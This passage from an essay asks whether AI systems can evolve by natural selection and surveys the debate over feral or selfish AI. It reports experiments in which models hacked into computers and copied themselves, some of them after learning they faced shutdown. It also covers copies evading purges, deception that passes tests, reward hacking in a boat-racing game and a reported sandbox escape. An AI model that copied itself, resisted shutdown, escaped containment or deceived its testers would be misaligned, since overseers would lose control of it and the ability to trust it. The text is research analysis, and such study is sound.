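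Platforms can be numerous. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite a study that followed 88 illegal marketplaces between 2011 and 2015, most of them small and short-lived. That is enough for selection to act on, but we can't tell from the number alone whether any of these marketplaces descended from a particular earlier one. The marketplaces Evolution and Agora offered the same services and charged sellers the same fees, so they may have had as few differences to pass on as coffee shops that follow one manual. Their sellers were also far from being parts, since many moved to other marketplaces and recovered within about three months.

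Buyers go where the sellers are, and sellers go where the buyers are. This makes a large marketplace hard to leave and a new one hard to start, which is a reason to expect that dependent sellers will rarely be found where platforms are numerous. The sellers who most resemble parts will therefore tend to be on the platforms with the fewest rivals and the fewest potential offspring.

A platform could still have offspring, as law firms do, if its former employees founded new platforms and copied its rules. Researchers could check for this by tracing where founders had worked and comparing the new platforms' rules with those of the old ones. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to describe a platform as a powerful environment than as a larger organism, even when the businesses on it cannot afford to leave.

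## What counts as reproduction for an AI system

Copying an AI system may take only minutes, compared with months to open a coffee shop. The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which produce text and can also operate software when connected to it. A model's abilities lie mainly in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which anyone with access can duplicate exactly. AI systems are therefore easy to copy accurately, unlike firms, but it is harder to say what has reproduced when someone copies one.

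Suppose a coffee chain gives each branch an AI assistant that orders milk and beans. The unit of selection could be the assistant running in one branch, the weights all the assistants share, a version of the model retrained for cafés, the instructions and notes one assistant works from, or the series of models the developer has released.

| Candidate | What the new one receives | What varies | Who does the copying | Resemblance to the parent |
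|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Weights from a file, and nothing from other running copies | Its instructions, its conversations and chance | The operator's servers | No closer than to any other copy |
| Set of weights | Every number in the file | Nothing | Anyone with the file | Exact |
| Fine-tune | The parent's weights, which further training then changes | The new training data | Usually a developer | Close, unless the retraining is heavy |
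| Merge | A combination of several models' weights | The choice of models and their proportions | Usually a developer | Partial, to each parent |
| Prompt and memory | The text of an agent's instructions and notes | The wording, and what the agent has noted down | A user, a firm or the agent | Exact at first, then less so |
| Developer's line of models | Data, code, know-how and sometimes weights | Whatever the developer changes | The developer | Depends on how much the developer changes |

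Most of these candidates are scaffolded reproducers, which means that, like viruses, they rely on outside machinery to reproduce. That does not rule them out, because *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that no organism supplies everything it needs to reproduce. But some of the candidates lack variation or heredity.

### Running copies and weights

When the chain opens a branch, the operator's servers start another assistant by loading the same weights. The running copies are like coffee shops that all follow one manual, and none is the parent of another. The copies behave differently because users tell them different things and because language models choose words partly at random, but new copies do not inherit these differences.

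A set of weights has a parent, the file that someone copied to make it. Hintze argues that weights copied this way cannot evolve, because perfect copying produces no new variation. Selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. But chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep those rates above zero, while a computer can easily copy a file without error.

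Hintze's conclusion is right about new designs but too strong about change in general. If people copy one model a million times and another a thousand times, the first becomes more common, just as one strain of bacteria can outgrow another in Lewontin's example. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold. But selection stops once the most copied model has displaced the rest, because no variation remains.

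### Fine-tunes and merges

People often create new variants by retraining existing models. A fine-tune is an existing model that has had further training, usually for a narrower task. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a new model. The original models remain intact, unlike firms in a merger.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these models carry a tag naming the model they came from, and the researchers used the tags to draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants. Five of its 18 children were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Models therefore differ a good deal in how many descendants they leave.

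To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptive data, such as licences, languages and tasks, giving more weight to rare terms. They included only fine-tunes, so that each model had one parent. Parents and children were much more alike than random pairs of models, which is evidence of heredity.

Siblings, however, were usually more alike than parents and children. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If two fine-tunes each changed a random tenth of their parent's traits, each would differ from the parent in 10% of traits, but they would differ from each other in up to 20%. The real fine-tunes must have been changing in similar directions, and the researchers found several:

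- About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and the changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms.
- Models that supported many languages tended to have children that supported only a few, usually including English.
- Children's documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derived models had documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

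Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits push models in these directions. That is plausible, but it is different from selection. Selection would favour permissive licences only if models with them had more offspring, and checking this would require counting offspring by licence.

Licences and language tags are also a poor substitute for weights. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, or retrain the model heavily without updating its description. Some siblings may look alike only because the same software filled in their descriptions. Since a fine-tune starts with its parent's weights, heredity is probably stronger than the descriptions suggest.

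Fine-tunes are thus the closest AI equivalent of the law firms' spin-offs. They are numerous, usually have one identifiable parent, and differ in ways their own offspring can inherit, though unlike the spin-offs they take nothing away from the parent.

### Prompts and memories

An agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as placing orders. Its prompt is its written instructions, and its memory may be as simple as a file of notes. Suppose one branch's assistant has noted how the weather affects demand for milk, and the manager of a new branch copies those notes to the new branch's assistant. The new assistant has a definite parent, and resembles it more than it resembles the assistants in other branches, even though they all have the same weights. The two will gradually diverge as they add to their notes. A third branch might copy either of them.

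Notes and prompts can therefore pass on what an agent has learned. But if the manager copies a paragraph from each of five branches, the new notes have no definite parent. Another model may also respond differently to the same text.

Text can spread without anyone copying the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a malicious prompt spread from one AI application to another. The prompt relied on each application to copy it, as a virus relies on its host's cells.

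### A developer's line of models

Large developers keep replacing their main model with a newer one. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes today's large systems as showing "persistence without descent". On this view, successive versions are one continuing system rather than parent and offspring, and developers improve it by retraining it and keeping the improvements. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

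The comparison with a building is less apt when a developer trains a new model from scratch. The old and new versions may share no weights, but the developer's data, code and staff persist. We could say that the developer persists and the models are its products.

Suppose five developers have each released ten versions, one after another. On Rainey's description, there are five persisting systems. On the other, there are 50 models, and each has exactly one successor except the latest five, which have none yet. No model has had more than one successor, so there is no selection by reproduction on either description. Some lines may end and others may gain more users, but that is selection by persistence or growth.

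The two descriptions lead to different conclusions when a line branches. If one version has several successors, and some of those have more successors than others, treating the whole line as a single persisting system hides the differences in reproduction that selection depends on. Researchers should count the successors and check what they inherit, as they would with strawberry runners.

If large AI systems persist without reproducing, their complex abilities come from training and design, as Yudkowsky thinks the complex features of companies do. They also could not combine with people as mitochondria did with their host cell, because that union joined two reproducing lineages. Rainey thinks such systems could still change the conditions under which people evolve.

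### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In the cases so far, people usually decide what to copy, but researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 systems to make working copies of themselves on another device they could access. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion.

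Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download. An agent whose model runs on a company's server can copy its own program and prompt but not the model, so the agent and its copy would both stop working if the company switched off the server.

Air and colleagues set a harder task, in which the system first had to break into the other computer. They tested several versions of Qwen, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba, as well as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The results for six of the models were:

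| Model | Weights to copy | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
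| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The highest success rate was for one model copying another's weights, which is not self-replication. Claude and GPT could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's, much as a cell copies a virus. Parentage is also unclear in a few runs, because the agent downloaded the weights from a public file on Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it started on.

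In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies on computers in different countries. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Such chains are probably rare. In the main experiments with the larger Qwen model, success rates excluding refusals were 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy. A system that could keep trying would do better, but its lineage would grow only if copies made an average of more than one new copy each before somebody shut them down.

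These were also easy targets. The researchers built them with a single simple weakness and no further defences, and told the agent which computer to attack. The target needed chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable computers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measured the component skills separately. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The chance of completing the whole process can be much lower than the average success rate on separate tasks. A system that had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, would succeed about 13% of the time. The leading models were also weaker at the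 later stages, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running.

Being able to replicate is also different from being inclined to. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues did report systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, but in a scenario where the systems discovered that people intended to shut them down. The two findings are compatible if systems do this mainly when an experimenter has given them a reason to.

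### Thousands of copies of one mind

An operator may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with identical weights, and the copies normally don't control whether the operator starts more. As long as they neither reproduce themselves nor pass on their notes, none can multiply at the others' expense, as in the earlier group of ten cooperators. In this respect they look even more like parts of a whole than a body's cells do, because cells can mutate.

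In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines software that emulates a person's brain closely enough to do her job. An employer could save the emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Most people would object to being deleted, but some might accept it because another copy would carry on their projects, or because they cared more about a cause than about their own survival. Shulman calls a group of copies willing to make this sacrifice a superorganism.

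As copies multiplied, competition would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the computers. Groups that allowed deletion would be more productive and could outbid the others for computing power, until they made up most of the population. This is selection by reproduction among lineages of copies. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman made a similar argument about intelligent software in general.

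Identical weights do not guarantee a common purpose, however. Suppose the coffee chain and its milk supplier use the same model to negotiate with each other, with one copy instructed to lower the price and the other to raise it.

In experiments by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 327 of 421 against the third. The researchers varied the target and the wording of the instructions but not the weights, so copies of one model can make opposite decisions about the same kind of request. This does not show that the copies would develop lasting loyalties of their own, since each run was a separate attempt at a short task.

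Memory could make such differences last. An assistant with a year of notes on one branch's problems may handle a new request differently from one that started this morning. Shulman similarly worried that experience might change copies' values, and he proposed deleting copies after a limited time and replacing them from the saved original. His superorganism therefore depends on regular resets as well as a common origin. Resetting today's agents would also require erasing their notes, because a new copy that inherited the notes could inherit the differences too.

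Today's copies might not accept deletion either. When Pan and colleagues told systems to avoid being shut down, some succeeded. Shulman's emulations accept deletion because of their values or their beliefs about survival, but a sentence in the prompt may be enough to change how current agents respond.

Shared weights still make copies alike in important ways. A flaw that causes one assistant to order too much milk may cause the same mistake in every branch on the same day. But copies can share a flaw without having goals about what happens to one another.

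### From copying to evolution

Even a system that copied itself without help might not evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* that the self-copying in these tests "is not yet a consequence of evolution". They still find it alarming because it could allow AI systems to spread in an open environment where nobody decides what gets copied.

The last copy in the chain across several countries had the same weights and original instructions as the first. If the researchers had let the chain run for a year, it might have produced a great many copies but few inherited differences for selection to act on. Copies in these experiments did differ in how they set up their computers, but each agent made its own choices about this, so there was little reason for a copy's setup to resemble its parent's.

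Hintze tried to supply the missing variation. Each of his tiny models wrote out a text that served as its genome. The text was a program for training a new model, which learned to write the same text. Mistakes in the writing were mutations, and offspring inherited the harmless ones. When "ever" became "evs." in a passage that the program ignored, all 20 offspring of the mutant had the same mistake.

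He then let 100 of these models compete. Each had a fixed amount of computing power, so those that used less of it per copy and copied themselves accurately left more working offspring. In 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. This meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. In another experiment, a lineage learned to play a simple block-catching game perfectly after 107 rounds of selection.

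The models were still scaffolded reproducers. Hintze's software ran the genomes and supplied the training, and an AI coding agent had written the first genomes. The models were also thousands of times smaller than those in the self-copying tests, and could do little besides copy themselves and play the game.

Two further experiments suggest why it would be hard for larger models to evolve like this. In one, models passed on their weights with small random changes. On average, the working models improved from 50% to only 57–60% at the block game. At the highest mutation rate, most of the populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve other populations stopped mutating because a mutation had disabled the instruction that altered the weights. That mutation spread because exact copies always worked.

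In the other experiment, a new model was trained on text generated by a small but real language model with 0.6 billion weights. The new model could reproduce the genome almost perfectly. But after about two days of training on a powerful chip, it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. For now, copying a large model directly takes little compute but introduces no new variation. Training a new model on the parent's output can introduce variation, but it takes much more compute and loses much of the parent's ability.

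Hintze also describes, but did not test, a model that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on data it has inherited and partly changed. He would call this Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, because the copies would inherit what their parents had acquired. But Lewontin's conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance. If the changes passed to further copies and affected how many copies there were, natural selection could act on them. Developers on Hugging Face already do much of this when they fine-tune one another's models, but Hintze knows of no AI system that does all of it by itself.

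## Whether people or open competition decide which AI systems spread

Nearly all of today's AI systems exist because somebody chose to make, retrain or copy them, but people can make such choices without controlling where they lead. A dog breeder can get gentler dogs by breeding only the gentle ones. But a café owner who would prefer an honest AI purchasing agent may buy a less honest one to match the lower milk prices her competitors pay. Researchers disagree about whether AI is undergoing breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and decide what gets copied, or is heading for ecosystem selection, which arises in an open environment where nobody makes those decisions.

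### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. His argument has five steps:

1. AI systems vary.
2. Later systems retain features of earlier ones.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Competition among firms and among countries determines which ones spread.
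5. Selfish systems tend to win this competition.

The first step, that AI agents will vary, is the easiest to accept. Hendrycks expects many different agents rather than a single all-powerful one, because firms and armies will adapt agents to their own purposes. The fine-tuned models on Hugging Face already vary a good deal.

The second step, which Hendrycks calls retention, is weaker than it looks because any similarity between successive versions is enough. He even counts a model trained from scratch if the developer reuses some of the old data or design. A coffee chain whose branches all follow one manual would pass this test, although its branches have no heredity for selection to act on. In an appendix, he gives a stricter version that requires differences between systems to persist and help cause the systems' success. Fine-tuned models probably meet it because they start with their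 parent's weights, but a developer's successive models may not.

A useful AI agent will gain users, but so will one that only appears useful, and a firm will hesitate to switch off an agent that its daily operations depend on. Hendrycks expects competition to increase this dependence, because firms that hold back from delegating to agents will lose to firms that don't. He expects managers to check an agent's work closely at first, stop after months without a mistake, and eventually give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

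He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and acquire abilities that their developers did not plan and do not fully understand. Developers accepted this because the newer methods worked better. This history supports the fourth step but not the fifth, because a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

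Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that helps spread an agent's own information, often at others' expense and not necessarily on purpose. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and so is software that takes over a task and puts people out of work. The definition is broad enough that it might also include power looms. His more worrying examples are agents that deceive people, seek power or make themselves hard to switch off.

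He thinks such agents will win because they have more options. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law for profit when it won't be caught. Suppose 1% of cafés' purchasing agents mislead suppliers when they can get away with it. They get slightly better prices, so each round of copying produces 1.05 copies of a dishonest agent for every copy of an honest one. After about 94 rounds, half of all agents would be dishonest. That would take about 94 years if cafés replaced their agents once a year, but only three months if they did so daily.

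But suppose suppliers catch 5% of the dishonest agents in each round, and the cafés delete those agents without copying them. The dishonest agents then leave 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 copies each on average and slowly die out. Competition favours dishonesty only if it adds more copies than detection removes.

Hendrycks argues that the causes of cooperation among animals probably would not make AI systems kind to people. One cause is the exchange of favours, but people may eventually have nothing to offer a far more capable system. Another is that animals help their relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups can also outcompete others, but a group of AI systems might do better without people in it. These arguments assume that AI systems are much more capable than people, so they have little bearing on a café's purchasing agent today.

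Hendrycks responds to the objection that people are doing the selecting by arguing that competition largely dictates what they select. He sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection if a firm has to choose whichever agent keeps it in business. He allows that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition.

### Gentle dogs and safe airlines

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this is a reason to expect selfishness. They think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His premises need only the broad meaning, which covers anything that meets the conditions, including dog breeding, but his conclusion relies on selection without an intelligent selector, which does tend to produce selfish creatures.

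They compare AI to domesticated animals. An animal usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds have become meek as a result. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI chose to develop it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced.

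Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the traits that evolve depend on what the breeders want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks worries that competition decides what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and regulators and courts also push them to be safe. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's poor security contributed to its bankruptcy.

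This comparison works best when customers are the ones at risk. Passengers do not want to be on a plane that crashes, but a café owner may profit from an agent that gets her cheaper milk by misleading her suppliers, and she may never find out that it did. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to anticipate everything that could go wrong, and even its developers don't fully understand it. They answer the second point by noting that breeders shaped the animals they wanted for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some of the potato plants they bred turned out to be poisonous.

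They do agree with Hendrycks that an AI system could go feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds on its own. If it copied itself without supervision, and the copies varied and competed for many generations, selfish systems would probably evolve. But very capable systems might plan their own development instead, in which case selection would still not be blind.

### Breeding for milk and breeding for intelligence

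In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder from ecosystem selection, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral. They warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheats and parasites, but they think breeder selection could also fail because of what developers breed AI systems for.

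A diagram in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* illustrates that farmers have mostly bred for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect their control over the animals. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, so the more they succeed, the better the systems may become at deceiving people and escaping control.

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Quillette also published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Developers have bred these programs for ability for decades, and they now easily beat grandmasters but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

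Chess is an easy case, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that gets better at writing software and operating computers also gets better at the tasks that escaping would require. Boudry is still right that it may have no tendency to try.

Developers can breed for obedience too, but doing so tends to leave them with a less capable model, even if obedience and ability are unrelated. Suppose a developer makes 100 variants of a model and keeps the most capable. If ability follows a bell curve, that variant will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If only ten variants pass a test of obedience, the most capable of those will be only about 1.5 above it, so a competitor with an easier test will usually have the more capable model. The loss of ability is greater still if the most capable variants tend to be the least obedient. Müller and colleagues mention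 this trade-off in their July 2026 reply to Boudry's comment, a condensed version of his essay.

The reply also argues that developers will inevitably judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. A million copies doing one task a day would cause about 100 disasters a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk but points out that breeders selected on outward traits for millennia. However, breeders' mistakes usually affected fewer individuals at once. The closest equivalent in farming may be a country that plants clones of a single potato variety, where one disease can ruin the whole crop.

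### When control misses a few

Müller and colleagues also consider what would happen if people tried to stop AI systems from reproducing but did not fully succeed. Imperfect control favours the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a system are running, and one in a thousand has a trait that makes it harder to find. Each purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The evasive copies' share rises from 0.1% to about 5% after the first purge, 71% after the second and 99% after the third. The first purge removes nearly 99% of all copies, but a fourth would remove only about half.

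The example holds only if copies inherit the evasive trait. If some copies survived only because nobody checked the computers they were on, the next generation would be as easy to find as the last. Selection also needs variation, which exact copies would not supply.

Boudry accepts that this could happen. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably get loose anyway. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones.

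Computer viruses are less reassuring than he suggests. He and Friederich had noted that most do not mutate, so the arms race has mainly been between human programmers. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems use resources that people need, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some of them. It would not have to be intelligent to do so, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without intelligence.

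### Many breeders or none

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication because nobody can control models with downloadable weights the way a farmer controls livestock. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select a model for docility, but a social media company may then select it for engagement, and a criminal for its ability to break into computers.

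Boudry replies that selection by many people acting separately is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, who often had no long-term plan. Dogs evolved in many directions because these people wanted different things. He expects varied demands on AI to make a single selfish type less likely in the same way. If a company bred AI systems to be addictive, he would blame its pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes, rather than blind evolution.

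But people with different aims can still push AI systems in the same direction. The fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues studied served many purposes, yet many of them changed in the same directions without coordination. Similarly, café owners with quite different menus may all prefer the agent that gets the cheapest milk.

Boudry and Friederich explain that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It happens when people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. Similarly, if café owners keep copying agents that happen to be dishonest, they are choosing which agents spread without intending to make agents less honest. Boudry can fairly call this breeding, but it isn't much of a safeguard. Somebody would have to notice the change and be able to stop the copying, which is difficult once the weights are on thousands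 of private computers.

### Whose interests deception serves

Breeders can select against dishonesty only if they can detect it. Müller and colleagues argue that AI models already deceive people, and that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety measures, so developers may not know which systems are safe. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. In his view, they learn from text that people wrote, including stories about scheming machines, so a model given a similar scenario will continue it with scheming, just as it will continue a romance with declarations of love.

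In Boudry's biological definition, deception must benefit the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing, but genes for better markings leave more copies. He says a language model in use gets no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

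That goes too far, because a popular model is likely to have more running copies and more fine-tunes, and a model can become popular by seeming more useful than it is. Hendrycks adds that training rewards answers that people believe are right, even when those people are mistaken. Deception can therefore affect what gets copied. But Boudry says that developers retrain models that behave deceptively. If so, selection may work against deception overall.

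Researchers could investigate this by comparing related models to see whether the more deceptive ones had more descendants, and whether those descendants were deceptive too. Neither Boudry's essays nor Müller and colleagues' reply cites such a comparison.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that it is circular to expect AI systems to hide their selfishness to pass their developers' tests. A system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception cannot explain how it became selfish. But a system could pass the tests without a selfish motive. If a variant happened to behave better in situations that looked like tests, it would pass more often than others, and its successors might inherit this tendency.

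Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people. They argue that this leverage could help the systems gain further capabilities, including the ability to copy themselves with inherited variation. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. An agent that imitates a fraudster can cost a supplier money even if the agent has nothing to gain.

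### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss experiments with evolving software. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is a simulated environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses which ones survive. Boudry recounts that such digital evolution produces parasites (in Tierra, programs that use another program's copying instructions instead of carrying their own), parasites of parasites, deception and arms races.

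Tierra is good evidence that selfish replicators can evolve without a breeder or intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to an escaped AI system, because nobody had first bred Tierra's programs to be docile. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still have many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. An escaped AI system might also stay fairly docile for a while, though nobody knows how long this would last if less docile copies spread faster.

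The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. In each cycle it picks one, uses a language model to write a changed version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to ecosystem selection, because the exploration is open-ended and the system improves its own ability to write code. Boudry objects that an agent's chance of being picked depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose.

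He is right about who sets the criteria, but these agents are still good candidates for units of selection. There are many of them, each new agent starts from the code of a definite parent, and agents that score well tend to have more offspring. Breeder selection can therefore create real lineages, whereas a developer's single line of successive models does not form one.

Criteria that people set can also favour behaviour that nobody wants. Hendrycks describes an AI agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent circled through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored more than agents that completed the course. If a coding agent found a similar trick, its offspring could fill the archive before anybody noticed.

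### How close ecosystem selection is

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry thought the comparison overblown, because the coronavirus's lineage had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misinterpreted them. They meant that experts had known how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have limited the danger. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes of transmission.

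The reply cites the recent self-copying tests as evidence that the danger is near. Those tests show that one necessary ability exists, but the copies had few inherited differences for selection to act on. The reply's title calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition", yet the reply also argues that people should be alarmed because their own intuition agrees with Hendrycks's.

They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people who apply it tend to ignore the costs of caution. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. He accepts that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe might justify an exception. The principle may justify acting before we know how close the danger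 is, but it isn't evidence of how close the danger is.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more practical test. They would check a system for five things:

- the ability to start new copies of itself
- prompts, memories or code that persist and that later copies can inherit
- ways for these to change
- pressures that favour some versions over others
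- access to the outside world, such as a browser or rented computers

They sum this up in the question "Can this system become a lineage?" One of their examples is an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during a single long run. By itself, this is learning rather than reproduction. It becomes relevant to selection if new agents inherit the changes and some changes lead to more new agents than others.

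### Rejected variants and runaway agents

If a developer decided not to release a new model because it kept exceeding its instructions in internal tests, the developer would be acting like a breeder who rejects a disobedient animal. Boudry expects developers to do this even when they are competing with one another.

A developer that withholds a variant could still reuse its weights, data or training methods in a successor, just as a breeder who refuses to sell a bad-tempered dog may still breed from it. A variant that behaved well in tests but badly elsewhere might also reach the public.

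Agents might also escape before anybody can reject them. A reader commented on Boudry's later essay that a system driven by OpenAI models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face. The reader took this as a sign that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The comment is weak evidence about what happened, but the incident it describes is a useful test of what "feral" should mean.

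If the account is accurate, people lost control of what the system did. But ecosystem selection also requires that some agents have more offspring than others, and that the offspring inherit the traits that gave their parents the advantage. The reader mentions "replication strategies" but doesn't say whether any copies differed or passed on their differences.

In an incident like this, the agents' weights would be unlikely to pass on anything new, because running a model normally doesn't change them. If the agents could exchange messages, the messages would be more likely to do so. If one agent posted a method, and others adopted it and posted improved versions, the method would have descendants even if no agent did. Useful methods could then displace useless ones without anybody choosing them. To check this, investigators would have to trace which messages drew on which earlier ones, and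 determine whether the methods that worked best were the ones that agents passed on.

A later model could also inherit the behaviour if its developer trained it on records of such an attack and rewarded what had succeeded. The developer could instead use those records to train the behaviour out. Either way, people would again decide what to pass on, although they might not recognise everything a new model could learn from the records.

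## Units made of people and AI together

An AI system that cannot evolve by itself might still be part of something that can. If parents copied their AI assistants for their children, families and assistants could form lineages together even if no assistant copied itself. A company could do something similar by copying the AI agents that run it each time it opened a new business. Rainey calls combinations like these composites. To be a unit of selection, a composite has to reproduce, and the new composites have to resemble the ones they came from.

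### A law for parents

Rainey argued in 2023 that a simple law could make people and their AI devices together into units of selection. The law would require everyone to own a device, and anyone who had a child to copy their device's contents to a new device for the child.

Suppose Anna's assistant has learned to remind her about medical check-ups, while Ben's has learned not to remind him. Under this law, Anna's children would get assistants that reminded them and Ben's would get assistants that didn't. There would be many such pairs of person and assistant, a pair would reproduce whenever the person had a child, and the new pairs would resemble the old. If reminders affected how many children people had, selection could favour one kind of pair over the other.

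The law would be an ecological scaffold, like the reeds in Rainey's pond, and he thinks selection would eventually make it unnecessary. The device would need its owner from the start, and he expects owners would come to need their devices too. He notes that families already do something a little like this when parents hand down an old phone with its apps still installed, or give a child a new one with the parents' subscriptions on it.

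People hand down hammers too, and a good hammer might occasionally affect how many children someone raises. Rainey accepts this similarity between hammers and AI, but he thinks AI differs because it can learn from its owner and respond at once, so owner and device could adapt to each other much faster.

He called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". In their introduction to the journal issue containing his paper, Carmel and colleagues placed it among the more speculative work.

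### Three routes

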